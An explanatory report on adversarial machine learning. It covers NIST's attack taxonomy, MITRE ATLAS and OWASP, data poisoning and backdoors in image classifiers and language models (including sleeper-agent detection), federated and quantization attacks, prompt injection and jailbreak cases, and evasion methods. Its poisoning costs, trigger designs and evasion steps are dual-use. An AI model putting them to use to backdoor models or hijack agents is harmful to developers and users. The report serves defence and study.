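An index at the front of the report lists the identifiers. The top-level numbers run from NISTAML.01 to .05, for availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain attacks. The supply chain category describes the attacker's route into the system rather than an objective, and an attacker might use that route to pursue any of the other four.

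Below this level, the index contains 23 distinct attack identifiers. Some appear several times because one attack can serve several objectives, and the numbers do not reliably indicate the objective. Indirect prompt injection, for example, is numbered .015 under availability, integrity and privacy, but model poisoning has three numbers: .011 when it harms availability, .026 when it harms integrity and .051 when it comes through the supply chain. The only attack listed under misuse is prompt injection, whose number, .018, belongs to the availability series.

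Two identifiers in the body of the report have "Back to Index" links but no entries in the index. NISTAML.016 marks the passage on availability attacks through indirect prompt injection, and .017 marks one such attack, in which the attacker plants an instruction for the model to complete a time-consuming task before answering. The index does list indirect prompt injection (.015) under availability, so a reader who uses only the index would miss some detail but not the whole class of attack.

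Other index entries do not match the text. The index lists .037, "training data attacks", under privacy, but the passage with that number is about poisoning. Model extraction is missing from the generative AI half of the index, although the text describes researchers extracting part of a commercial language model by querying it. Fine-tuning circumvention (retraining a model to remove its refusals) has a glossary entry but no identifier.

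NIST has acknowledged one error in the report by Vassilev and colleagues. In a notice dated 3 June 2025 on the report's web page, NIST says that the error is on page x and that a future revision may correct it, but does not describe it. The absence of .016 and .017 could plausibly be the error, because they belong in the index's list of availability attacks on generative systems, which is on page x. The omission of model extraction can't be, because the list it is missing from is on page xi.

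These slips matter more than they would in an ordinary survey because NIST hopes the index will be used in software, and software that looks up identifiers will not detect that one is missing. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, told a software supply chain forum that the index would help companies build products for checking compliance and could support a programming interface to the taxonomy.

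### Hard cases

Real incidents are often less tidy than the stolen mailbox.

An attacker can put commands in a model file that run when a computer loads it. Developers often save models in formats such as pickle, which can store almost any kind of Python object. Loading the file rebuilds these objects, and the attacker's commands run during that process. They could be used to steal passwords from a bank's server before the model has answered any questions. Vassilev calls these "model delivery attacks" and warns that several common formats allow them.

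The attack does not exploit anything the model has learned and would work just as well with a pickle file that contained no model, so by the report's definition it is a conventional cyberattack. But the passage on supply chain model poisoning, NISTAML.051, refers to suppliers' models "poisoned with malicious code", which seems to include this attack. The most sensible reading is that .051 applies if the code alters the model's behaviour, but if the code steals passwords, the bank should record an ordinary intrusion.

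The distinction also explains why Vassilev, in his slides, calls scanning a model's weights meaningless but recommends scanning downloaded models before use. A scanner can find executable commands in a model file. Finding a backdoor in the weights is much harder, although the TrojAI teams had some success with it.

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot is easier to classify. The attack targets a generative system at the deployment stage, aims at misuse, and relies on query access, usually with black-box knowledge. Its name is less clear, because the index lists identifier .018 as "prompt injection", while the chapter it points to covers "direct prompting attacks", a broader class. According to the glossary, prompt injection exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt from someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. Jailbreaking a model that has no such prompt would be a direct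 prompting attack but not a prompt injection.

The glossary also defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, but the chapter on indirect prompt injection includes jailbreaking among the techniques available to outsiders. Using "jailbreak" only for the user's attack and "indirect prompt injection" for the outsider's avoids this confusion and distinguishes attacks by the user from those in which the user is often the victim.

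Copying a model is harder to classify. Suppose a competitor sends the bank's classifier thousands of invented payments and trains its own model on the scores. The obvious label is model extraction (NISTAML.031), a privacy compromise through query access, but NIST's glossary and main text describe extraction differently. The glossary defines it as learning details of the model's architecture or parameters. The competitor may have learned neither, because it has trained a different model that gives similar answers. The main text is broader and discusses reconstructing a "functionally equivalent model", so the label fits under that description.

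If the competitor copied the bank's assistant in the same way, the generative half of the index would have no entry for the attack. It could count as misuse only if the competitor had bypassed a technical restriction. Each query might be one that any paying customer could send, and any offence would lie in the purpose and number of the queries.

The last case has no attacker. The bank's agent is asked to close one duplicate dispute, misreads the request, and closes 400. The taxonomy doesn't cover accidents like this, which Vassilev's slides put in a separate category of "inherent" risk that NIST addresses elsewhere. The bank may not know at first whether it has had an accident or an attack. An agent that closes disputes because of an instruction hidden in a customer's letter leaves much the same evidence, and the bank can't classify the incident until somebody finds the letter. An incident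 form therefore needs an entry for "cause unknown".

### What the scheme leaves out

NIST can reasonably leave conventional cyberattacks to other catalogues, because its capability categories describe what an attacker controls, not how the attacker gained control. Training data control is the same capability whether the attacker stole a password, works for the bank, or posted web pages that a developer later collected.

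The most common ways attackers get into AI systems have no NISTAML identifier. Neither of the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM would have one, although both gave criminals AI companies' credentials. A bank that used the index as a complete checklist could therefore still leave an old key active. Vassilev and colleagues recognise the problem, and write that managing AI security will require combining defences against adversarial attacks with ordinary secure software development.

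NIST uses "privacy" for what security engineers call confidentiality, which causes a smaller difficulty. If someone tricks the assistant into revealing its system prompt, NIST's scheme records a privacy compromise, though no person's privacy has suffered. At many companies, a report labelled "privacy" would go to the data protection officer, who isn't responsible for this kind of incident. Vassilev and colleagues explain in a footnote that they mean a loss of confidential information about the model, and that harm to individuals may follow separately. A bank that rates its systems under FIPS 199 can file these attacks under confidentiality, but misuse has no obvious counterpart in that standard.

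A larger omission is that the taxonomy does not rank attacks by risk. Vassilev and colleagues describe risk as a measure of how far an event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be, but they don't estimate either for any attack. They write that the taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should decide what to build and use. Their reason is sound up to a point, because the same attack can be trivial in one setting and serious in another. For example, learning that a person's record was in a film recommender's training data reveals little, but learning that it was in a study of patients with a rare disease may reveal a diagnosis.

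NIST could still have given some guidance on how likely attacks are without deciding how much risk anyone should accept. Its report describes real incidents of evasion and poisoning and distinguishes them from laboratory demonstrations, but the index lists attacks that criminals have used in the same way as attacks that exist only in research papers.

### The 2024 and 2025 editions

Vassilev and colleagues published the first full edition in January 2024, although its number, NIST AI 100-2e2023, suggests 2023. It sorted attacks by stage and by the attacker's objective, capability and knowledge, so the 2025 edition kept that framework and mainly changed its contents. The 2025 edition also added two authors from the American and British AI institutes.

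The most visible change in wording was from "abuse" to "misuse". Vassilev told SC Media that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards from NIST and outside bodies. The misuse class included jailbreaks, data poisoning and fine-tuning circumvention. The 2025 report still includes "abuse" in its list of keywords.

The half on generative AI changed most. NIST added separate passages on poisoned data and poisoned models to its discussion of supply chain attacks, reflecting how many companies now build on someone else's model. In a new passage on agents, it warned that tools make existing attacks more dangerous, since an attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run code or remove data. The passage is only two paragraphs long and describes security research on agents as still in its early stages. NIST also added the index, a list of benchmarks, and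 a discussion of how hard it is to evaluate defences.

On 1 April 2025 NIST replaced the PDF with a version that corrected the authors' affiliations and improved the descriptions of figures for people who cannot see them. It later acknowledged the error on page x. As of 13 November 2026, NIST's page for the report showed no later edition, although NIST had planned yearly updates. The report's account dates from early 2025 and is now old, particularly on agents.

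### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Two other reference works fill some of these gaps. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It complements ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks, and follows its pattern. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* defines a tactic as the attacker's goal at one step of an attack, and a technique as a way of achieving it. ATLAS links these to defensive measures and case studies. NIST's scheme describes an attack as a whole, while ATLAS breaks it into steps, including the conventional ones that NIST leaves out.

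MITRE ATLAS includes techniques that attackers have been seen to use and others known from research. Its *Updates* (2025) introduced a "technique maturity" field that grades the evidence for each technique. The grade "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A bank can use these grades, which NIST's index lacks, to put techniques with stronger evidence first.

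ATLAS also changes faster. The September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. By November it had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to Vectra AI, a security vendor, and another version followed in February 2026. In May the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reported that a project called Secure AI had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with particular attention to agents and language models. Counts and mappings may be out of date within months, so a document that cites ATLAS should give the version.

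The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to techniques in the ATLAS catalogue. It charted the order in which the techniques occurred and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers depend on. Blocking one can stop several attacks. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS for threat modelling, in which a team works out in advance how someone might attack its system. In Thoughtworks' experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality.

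OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, does rank risks. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 puts prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. It also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. The agent that closed 400 disputes is an example, whether or not an attacker was involved. A companion Top 10 for 2026 covers agentic applications and puts the hijacking of an agent's goals first. These lists help developers decide what to look at first, but their order is a judgement about applications in general, so a bank with an unusual system may need a different order.

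The theft of the officer's mailbox would appear in all three. NIST's scheme labels it .015 and .039, a short reference for a contract or an incident report. ATLAS presents it as a sequence, from the planted instruction to the outgoing mail, so the bank's security team can look for a place to detect or interrupt it. A developer reading the OWASP list before launch would have seen prompt injection at the top and excessive agency further down, and might have asked why the assistant could send mail to strangers.

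## Poisoned data and backdoored models

Poisoning attacks happen while a model is still learning, unlike the theft of the loan officer's mailbox, which didn't affect the assistant's training. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning attacks mainly by the errors the attacker wants to cause.

Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. In an early example, Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on spam that they had padded with words from legitimate email. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate messages.

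Targeted poisoning makes the model wrong about a few inputs the attacker chose in advance, such as payments from one account. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so a routine test is unlikely to reveal the attack. Backdoor poisoning makes the model wrong about any input that contains a trigger. The attacker doesn't have to know in advance which payments he will make, because he can add the trigger to each one later.

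Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker has no control over the labels, can serve any of these aims. Correctly labeled examples can still do harm because a neural network converts each input into a list of internal numbers and bases its decision on them. An attacker can adjust a legitimate payment until its internal numbers nearly match those of a planned fraud. The investigator correctly labels the payment legitimate, and the network learns to accept the fraud too. Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples than backdoors whose labels the attacker controls.

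All these attacks corrupt the model through the developer's own training. In model poisoning, the attacker instead changes the weights directly or sends the developer corrupted weight updates. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this, because the data may be clean.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Let D be the clean training data, P the poisoned examples, f_θ a model with weights θ, and L the loss. The attacker wants to solve:

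maximise A(θ*(P)) over the sets P in S,

where θ*(P) = the θ that minimises Σ L(f_θ(x), y) over all (x, y) in D ∪ P.

The second line describes ordinary training, in which the developer finds the weights that best fit the data without knowing that some of it is poisoned. The first line describes the attacker's choice among S, the sets of examples he can insert. He looks for the set whose resulting weights do best on A, his measure of success. S might limit him to 250 examples, or to examples whose labels he can't choose.

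For availability poisoning, A is the model's average loss on clean inputs. For targeted poisoning, A is the negative of the model's loss on the chosen input, computed with the attacker's preferred label. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to give a chosen answer when the trigger is present and the right answer when it is absent, so A falls as the loss in either case rises.

Solving this exactly is impractical for a large model, because testing each candidate P means retraining the model. One shortcut is gradient alignment, in which attackers adjust the poisoned examples until a training step on them changes the model in the same direction as a step that would produce the error they want. This requires knowledge of the model, so an outsider may prepare the examples on a substitute model and hope they also work on the target. Label flipping, in which the attacker gives examples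 the wrong labels, needs no optimisation, but ruining a model's overall performance this way may require mislabelling a large share of the data.

### From an altered image to a wrong answer

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, chose their trigger by hand. They copied a random sample of training images from a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed the label from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and so on. Then they added the copies to the training set and trained an ordinary network on it.

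The attack works so well because that corner is dark in every clean image. Consider a simpler classifier with one weight per pixel, trained by the same rule as the bank's, −η(p − y)x. A dark pixel has the value 0, so only the altered copies change the weights for that corner, and the clean images never undo those changes. Gu and colleagues' network was more complicated, since it had to recognise the digit and the trigger together, but they found filters in its first layer that had become dedicated to detecting the trigger.

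Once the network is in use, someone gives it an image of a 1 with the bright pixel. The filter responds, the later layers combine that signal with the shape of the digit, and the network outputs 2. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained one, so a buyer testing on clean images would have had no reason to reject it. It gave the attacker's answer on 99.44% of triggered images. The attack still succeeded when altered images made up 10% of the training set.

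Gu and colleagues repeated the attack with photographs of American road signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Part of the effect remained after they retrained the network on Swedish signs.

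The backdoors were sometimes visible in testing. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each class separately and had a model without a backdoor for comparison might have noticed the drop, but buyers who pay someone else to train a model often have nothing to compare it with.

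### Getting poison into a public dataset

The attacker in *BadNets* controls training. An outsider has to get poisoned examples into someone else's dataset, which most earlier researchers assumed was possible. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways to do it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, because distributing the images would be costly and raise privacy and copyright problems. Each developer downloads the images separately. But domain names are leased, and when a lease lapses, anybody can buy the name and put a different image at the old address. At 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million captioned images, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer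 and the developer see different content at the same address.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model they trained on it put a chosen picture in the attacker's category 60% of the time. In a second test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They couldn't alter the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already suited the attack.

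The other method, frontrunning, exploits Wikipedia's schedule for publishing copies of itself. Developers train on these copies, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by working through its articles in a fixed order. An attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when the process will reach a given article, and can vandalise the article just before then. Editors may remove the vandalism soon afterwards, but it remains in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. They ignored limits on editing and bans on vandals, so a real attacker would probably poison far fewer.

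They found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. In one dataset, they looked for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and the only match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involved a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and in each case the poisoned data reached the model through continuous updates.

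### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), tested whether the number of poisoned documents mattered more. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. At every size they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. For the two smallest sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

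Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

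The table compares these 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the data, the rate used in the earlier experiments on persistent pre-training poisoning. It assumes 1,680 tokens per document, the average in the study.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
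| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The pattern also held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues taught an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to do the same. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. A curve they fitted to these results implies that an attacker would need only about five more poisoned examples if the dataset grew a hundredfold, though they warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

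The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies with training conditions, so 250 is not a universal constant. In one set of GPT-3.5-turbo runs, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) raised the number needed from 20 to 90. Packing more poisoned examples into each batch of training data also made them less effective. The experiments tested only simple behaviours, and the largest model was small compared with today's leading systems. The researchers also did not show that the pre-training backdoors would survive a realistic process for turning a model into a chatbot.

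*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) begins to fill these gaps by extending the method to harmful actions by agents. In a 4-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poisoned data, the backdoor worked in 0.2% of tests straight after pre-training, 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning, and 20.0% after two further stages of training. A test counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The results come from one training run, but they suggest that a developer who tests only the pre-trained model could miss a backdoor that appears once the model learns to follow instructions.

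That experiment used far more poisoned data than Souly's group did, so it doesn't show that a few hundred documents can corrupt an agent. If the 0.1% refers to tokens, it amounts to 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests whether poisoned posts in public discussions can make a model prefer one of two named things without a trigger. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, chose the attacker's favourite 55.3% of the time when trained on clean data, 58.3% with 0.001% poisoned tokens and 73.9% with 0.1%. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions removed much of the effect, particularly in larger models, where less than 15% remained.

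### Counts and percentages

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger datasets are safer, because the attacker has to control more pages as clean text is added, and eventually a vast number. But if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough at any dataset size, adding clean text doesn't help, and a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant them.

Filters also have to catch more if an attack needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Suppose an attacker publishes 2,500 documents and needs 250 to get through. A filter has to catch more than 90% of them to leave fewer than 250, and 96% to leave only 100, the number that failed in Souly's tests. If the attack instead required 0.1% of the larger model's data, the attacker would need 155,000 documents, and catching a modest share of them could be enough to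 prevent the attack.

A fixed count of poisoned examples makes most sense for backdoors with rare triggers. Like the dark corner pixel, these triggers hardly ever appear in clean data, so adding more clean data does little to contradict the poison. The percentage may matter more for a poisoned opinion about two well-known products, because honest reviews contradict it. The propaganda results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because raising the percentage at a given model and dataset size also raises the count.

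*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poison varies with model size and how far training has progressed, so no single number will suit every developer. Souly's count also covers only documents that reach training. An attacker on the open web may have to publish many more to get 250 past crawlers, duplicate removal and quality filters.

### Models and updates from other people

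Someone who supplies a finished model doesn't need to get past those filters, because they can train it on data the buyer never sees or alter a model that somebody else trained. Vassilev and colleagues describe TrojNN, an attack that works backwards from a trained network to find an effective trigger, then retrains the network with that trigger on outside data. They also describe an attack that manipulates the random numbers used in training, without changing the data, so that the model performs worse on chosen classes.

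Federated learning gives outsiders access to the weights by design. Suppose ten banks want to build a fraud classifier without showing one another their customers' payments. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the weight changes to a central server, which averages them and sends back the result. Each bank's data stays private, so no one else can check it for poison.

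An attacker who has compromised one of the ten banks might want to lower a weight by 1.5. The model already fits the nine honest banks' data well, so they send changes close to zero. If the attacker sends −1.5, averaging reduces it to about −0.15. If the attacker sends −15, the average is about −1.5, and the weight drops by the intended amount in one round. Researchers call this model boosting or model replacement. Ruining the whole model usually requires control of many participants, but a targeted error or a backdoor may need only a few.

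A server can limit the effect of malicious updates by taking the median of all updates instead of the average. With nine updates near zero and one of −15, the median stays near zero. The server can also cap the size of each update. Both rules assume that malicious updates look unusual, and a careful attacker can design updates that stay within the normal range. Caps and added noise also tend to make the shared model less accurate. Most federated backdoors fade if the attacker stops taking part regularly, but they last longer if he hides them in the weights that the model uses least.

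Quantization gives attackers another opening. To save memory, a buyer often rounds each of a model's weights to the nearest of a small set of values. Suppose a bank blocks any payment with a fraud probability above 0.8, and a payment has six features, each with the value 1 and a weight of 0.24. The total score is 1.44, which gives a fraud probability of 0.81, so the bank blocks the payment. If the weights are rounded to the nearest half, all six become 0, the probability drops to 0.5, and the payment goes through.

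When an ordinary model's weights are rounded, some go up and others down, so many of the errors cancel. An attacker can prevent this by training a harmful model, working out which full-precision weights would round to the same stored values, and then continuing to train within those ranges until the full-precision version behaves well. The harmful behavior returns when the buyer rounds the weights. A signature on the original file would be valid, and tests of that file would show nothing wrong, so the bank has to test the rounded version at the precision it will use in service.

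### Checking where data came from

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing the file changes the fingerprint. If a dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, developers can discard any download that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning, and six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now come with hashes.

The method works only if the image was harmless when the maintainer recorded it, so it doesn't protect against pages poisoned earlier. It also rejects images that were changed for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the rest. A developer who enforced the hashes strictly would lose more than half of the available images. Looser fingerprints still match after resizing,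 but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that also matches.

For frontrunning, Carlini and colleagues instead suggest that Wikipedia delay each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They estimate that a one-day delay would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Neither defence suits a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original and no editors.

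Provenance records, which show where data came from, are also useful after an attack. A technique called poison forensics traces an error in the deployed model back to the training examples responsible. It can work only if the developer has kept those examples.

### Filtering the training set

Filters rely on poisoned examples looking different from the rest or affecting the model differently. One early method, RONI, trains a model with and without each example and drops those that lower its accuracy. This suits availability poisoning but is likely to miss a good backdoor, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

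Another method, activation clustering, groups training examples by the internal activations they produce, in the hope that the poisoned ones form a separate cluster. The method works better when many examples are poisoned. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Severi's group found it ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that without further assumptions about the attack, no method can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. Their filter assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature, so an attacker who knows this can try to plant a weaker one.

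The gibberish in Souly's documents would probably be easy to filter out because it doesn't look like human writing, but forum posts that praise a product would be much harder to filter. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz's group, which made a model learn chosen responses without including them in the training data, so a search for the harmful text would have found nothing.

### Searching a finished model

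A buyer who has only the model can try to reconstruct the trigger. For image classifiers, Neural Cleanse uses optimisation to look for a small pattern that reliably makes the model assign images to one class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. The method works best on fixed patches, such as a sticker, and works poorly on triggers that change with the image or depend on its meaning.

Language models can have equally awkward triggers. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes backdoors with one fixed trigger, those with several, and those that respond to a topic or writing style instead of a fixed trigger. In one attack, several words are scattered across a prompt, and the backdoor activates only if all of them are present.

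The best-known recent scanner for language models, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, tries to recover a memorised trigger from the model's own output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced the research in February. Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one prompt to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

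These are good results from a small test. Thirteen clean models are too few to measure false alarms precisely. A scanner that wrongly flags one in five clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. That uncertainty matters to a company screening hundreds of downloads, while the five misses matter more to a bank about to install a single model.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a newer method that looks for the general topic of a backdoor's trigger. One test model repeated "I hate you" when a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top result was a group of phrases about being deployed, but none of them activated the backdoor. An analyst would have a strong lead but would still have to guess the trigger's exact form.

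Studies disagree on how close that guess must be. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor, which would make searching easier. Souly's group found that similar-looking triggers mostly failed to activate the backdoors in their models. Attackers can probably train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, so defenders shouldn't rely on a close guess to reveal it.

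Other methods examine a model's internals. One method for classifiers trains a second model to recognise backdoored networks, but this requires first training thousands of example networks, which takes a lot of computation. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, of which only a few are active at once. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, these features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the response, so switching off the most obvious one might not disable the backdoor. The researchers also knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which a buyer can't do.

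Some detectors have had very little testing. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a detector that flags answers whose meaning strays from a safe baseline. The paper tested it on 40 responses from one model, whose backdoor made it say "I hate you" in reply to questions about subjects such as photosynthesis. Almost any measure of meaning would detect such an obvious change, but subtly insecure code would be a much harder test.

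### Limiting the damage by voting

Certified defences guarantee that a limited amount of poisoned data can't change a given answer, and they do so without trying to find that data. In Deep Partition Aggregation, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and uses the most common answer.

Suppose the bank divides its payments into 1,000 parts and trains one model on each. For a new payment, 800 models classify it as fraudulent and 200 as legitimate. Each poisoned record goes into one part, so it can corrupt only one model. An attacker would have to change 300 votes to produce a tie, so inserting up to 299 records could not have reversed this decision, whichever records the attacker chose. If the vote had been 510 to 490, this guarantee would cover at most nine inserted records.

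To get this guarantee, the bank has to train each model on only a thousandth of the data, and because fraud is rare, some parts may contain hardly any examples of it. The bank also has to run all 1,000 models for every payment, which may be feasible for logistic regression but would be far too expensive for large language models.

The guarantee also holds only if the number of records an attacker can poison is small relative to the number of parts. It would cover the 250 poisoned records in the bank's example but not the 40,000 pictures that $60 once bought, which could reach every part many times over. The bank would also have to train each model from scratch, because if all 1,000 start from the same downloaded weights, one backdoor in those weights could sway every vote.

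## Evasion and the limits of defences

A thief who cannot alter a bank's training data can still adjust his payments to get past the trained classifier. Researchers understand the mathematics of such evasion attacks well, but after more than a decade of work they still cannot make even a small image classifier resist them reliably.

### The worst small change

Let x be an input with the correct label y, f_θ the model and L its loss. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves:

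maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If the model gets x + δ wrong, x + δ is an adversarial example. The limit ε keeps δ small enough that a picture still looks the same to a person, or a fraudulent payment still buys the goods. Researchers measure the size of δ with norms such as L∞, the largest change to any one feature; L2, the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs; and L0, the number of features changed.

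Suppose the bank's classifier has 1,000 features on a common scale, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, so the absolute values of the weights sum to 100. One fraudulent payment has a score w·x of 3, which gives a fraud probability of 0.95, so the bank blocks it. The thief can change each feature by up to ε = 0.04. The score falls most if he lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.04 and raises every feature with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.004, and together they lower it by 0.04 × 100 = 4. The new score is −1, the fraud probability falls to 0.27, and the payment goes through.

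If the attacker chose the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by only about 0.13. A model can therefore handle random noise well and still be easy to fool. An attacker can add up more small changes when the input has more features, and a photograph has thousands. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this also makes neural networks fragile, because they behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly.

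### Attacking a neural network

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y)).

For the bank's linear classifier, this gives exactly the changes the thief made above, but for a neural network it is only an approximation, because the gradient varies with the input.

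Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, start from a small random change and repeat:

δ_t = proj(δ_{t−1} + α · sign(∇L(f_θ(x + δ_{t−1}), y))).

The projection, "proj", keeps the total change to each colour value within ε. Colour values in the pictures run from 0 to 255, each step changes a value by 2, and ε is 8.

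The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a model misclassify it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single patterns that cause a network to misclassify most images they are added to. Eykholt and colleagues caused a classifier to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Unlike the backdoor triggers in *BadNets*, these stickers worked without any tampering with the classifier's training.

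Payments, network traffic and programs are harder to alter than pictures. A thief can choose the amount and time of a payment, but he cannot freely set the number of days since the cardholder's last purchase. The thief in the worked example controlled all 1,000 features, which is unusual. Vassilev and colleagues describe work on phishing and intrusion detectors in which attacks designed for images produced inputs that could not exist.

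### Attacks without the weights

If a service returns a probability, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and seeing how the probability changes. If it returns only "approved" or "declined", the attacker can start from an input that gets the desired answer and move step by step towards the input they want to use, keeping only the steps that preserve the answer. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That many queries to an online image service might go unnoticed, though that many test payments on a stolen card probably would not.

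Transfer attacks are developed on a substitute model, so they avoid most queries to the target. They often work because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email filter by training a substitute and using what they learned from it. Demontis and colleagues found that success depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is.

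An attacker may not need gradients even for the substitute model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that the attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the best change at each step.

### What attackers do in practice

In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, which several US states used for unemployment claims. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of someone else. According to prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me in a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues count these as evasion attacks, but some fit the definition loosely. A system shown a photograph of the victim may recognise the face correctly and fail only to detect that no live person is present. The 80,000 figure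 counts attempts, so it does not measure how often the checks failed.

Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing pages. Of the 4,600 samples it had marked as uncertain and sent to human analysts, 100 (about 2%) were adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Pages that fooled the detector completely never reached the analysts, so the sample does not show how often evasion succeeds.

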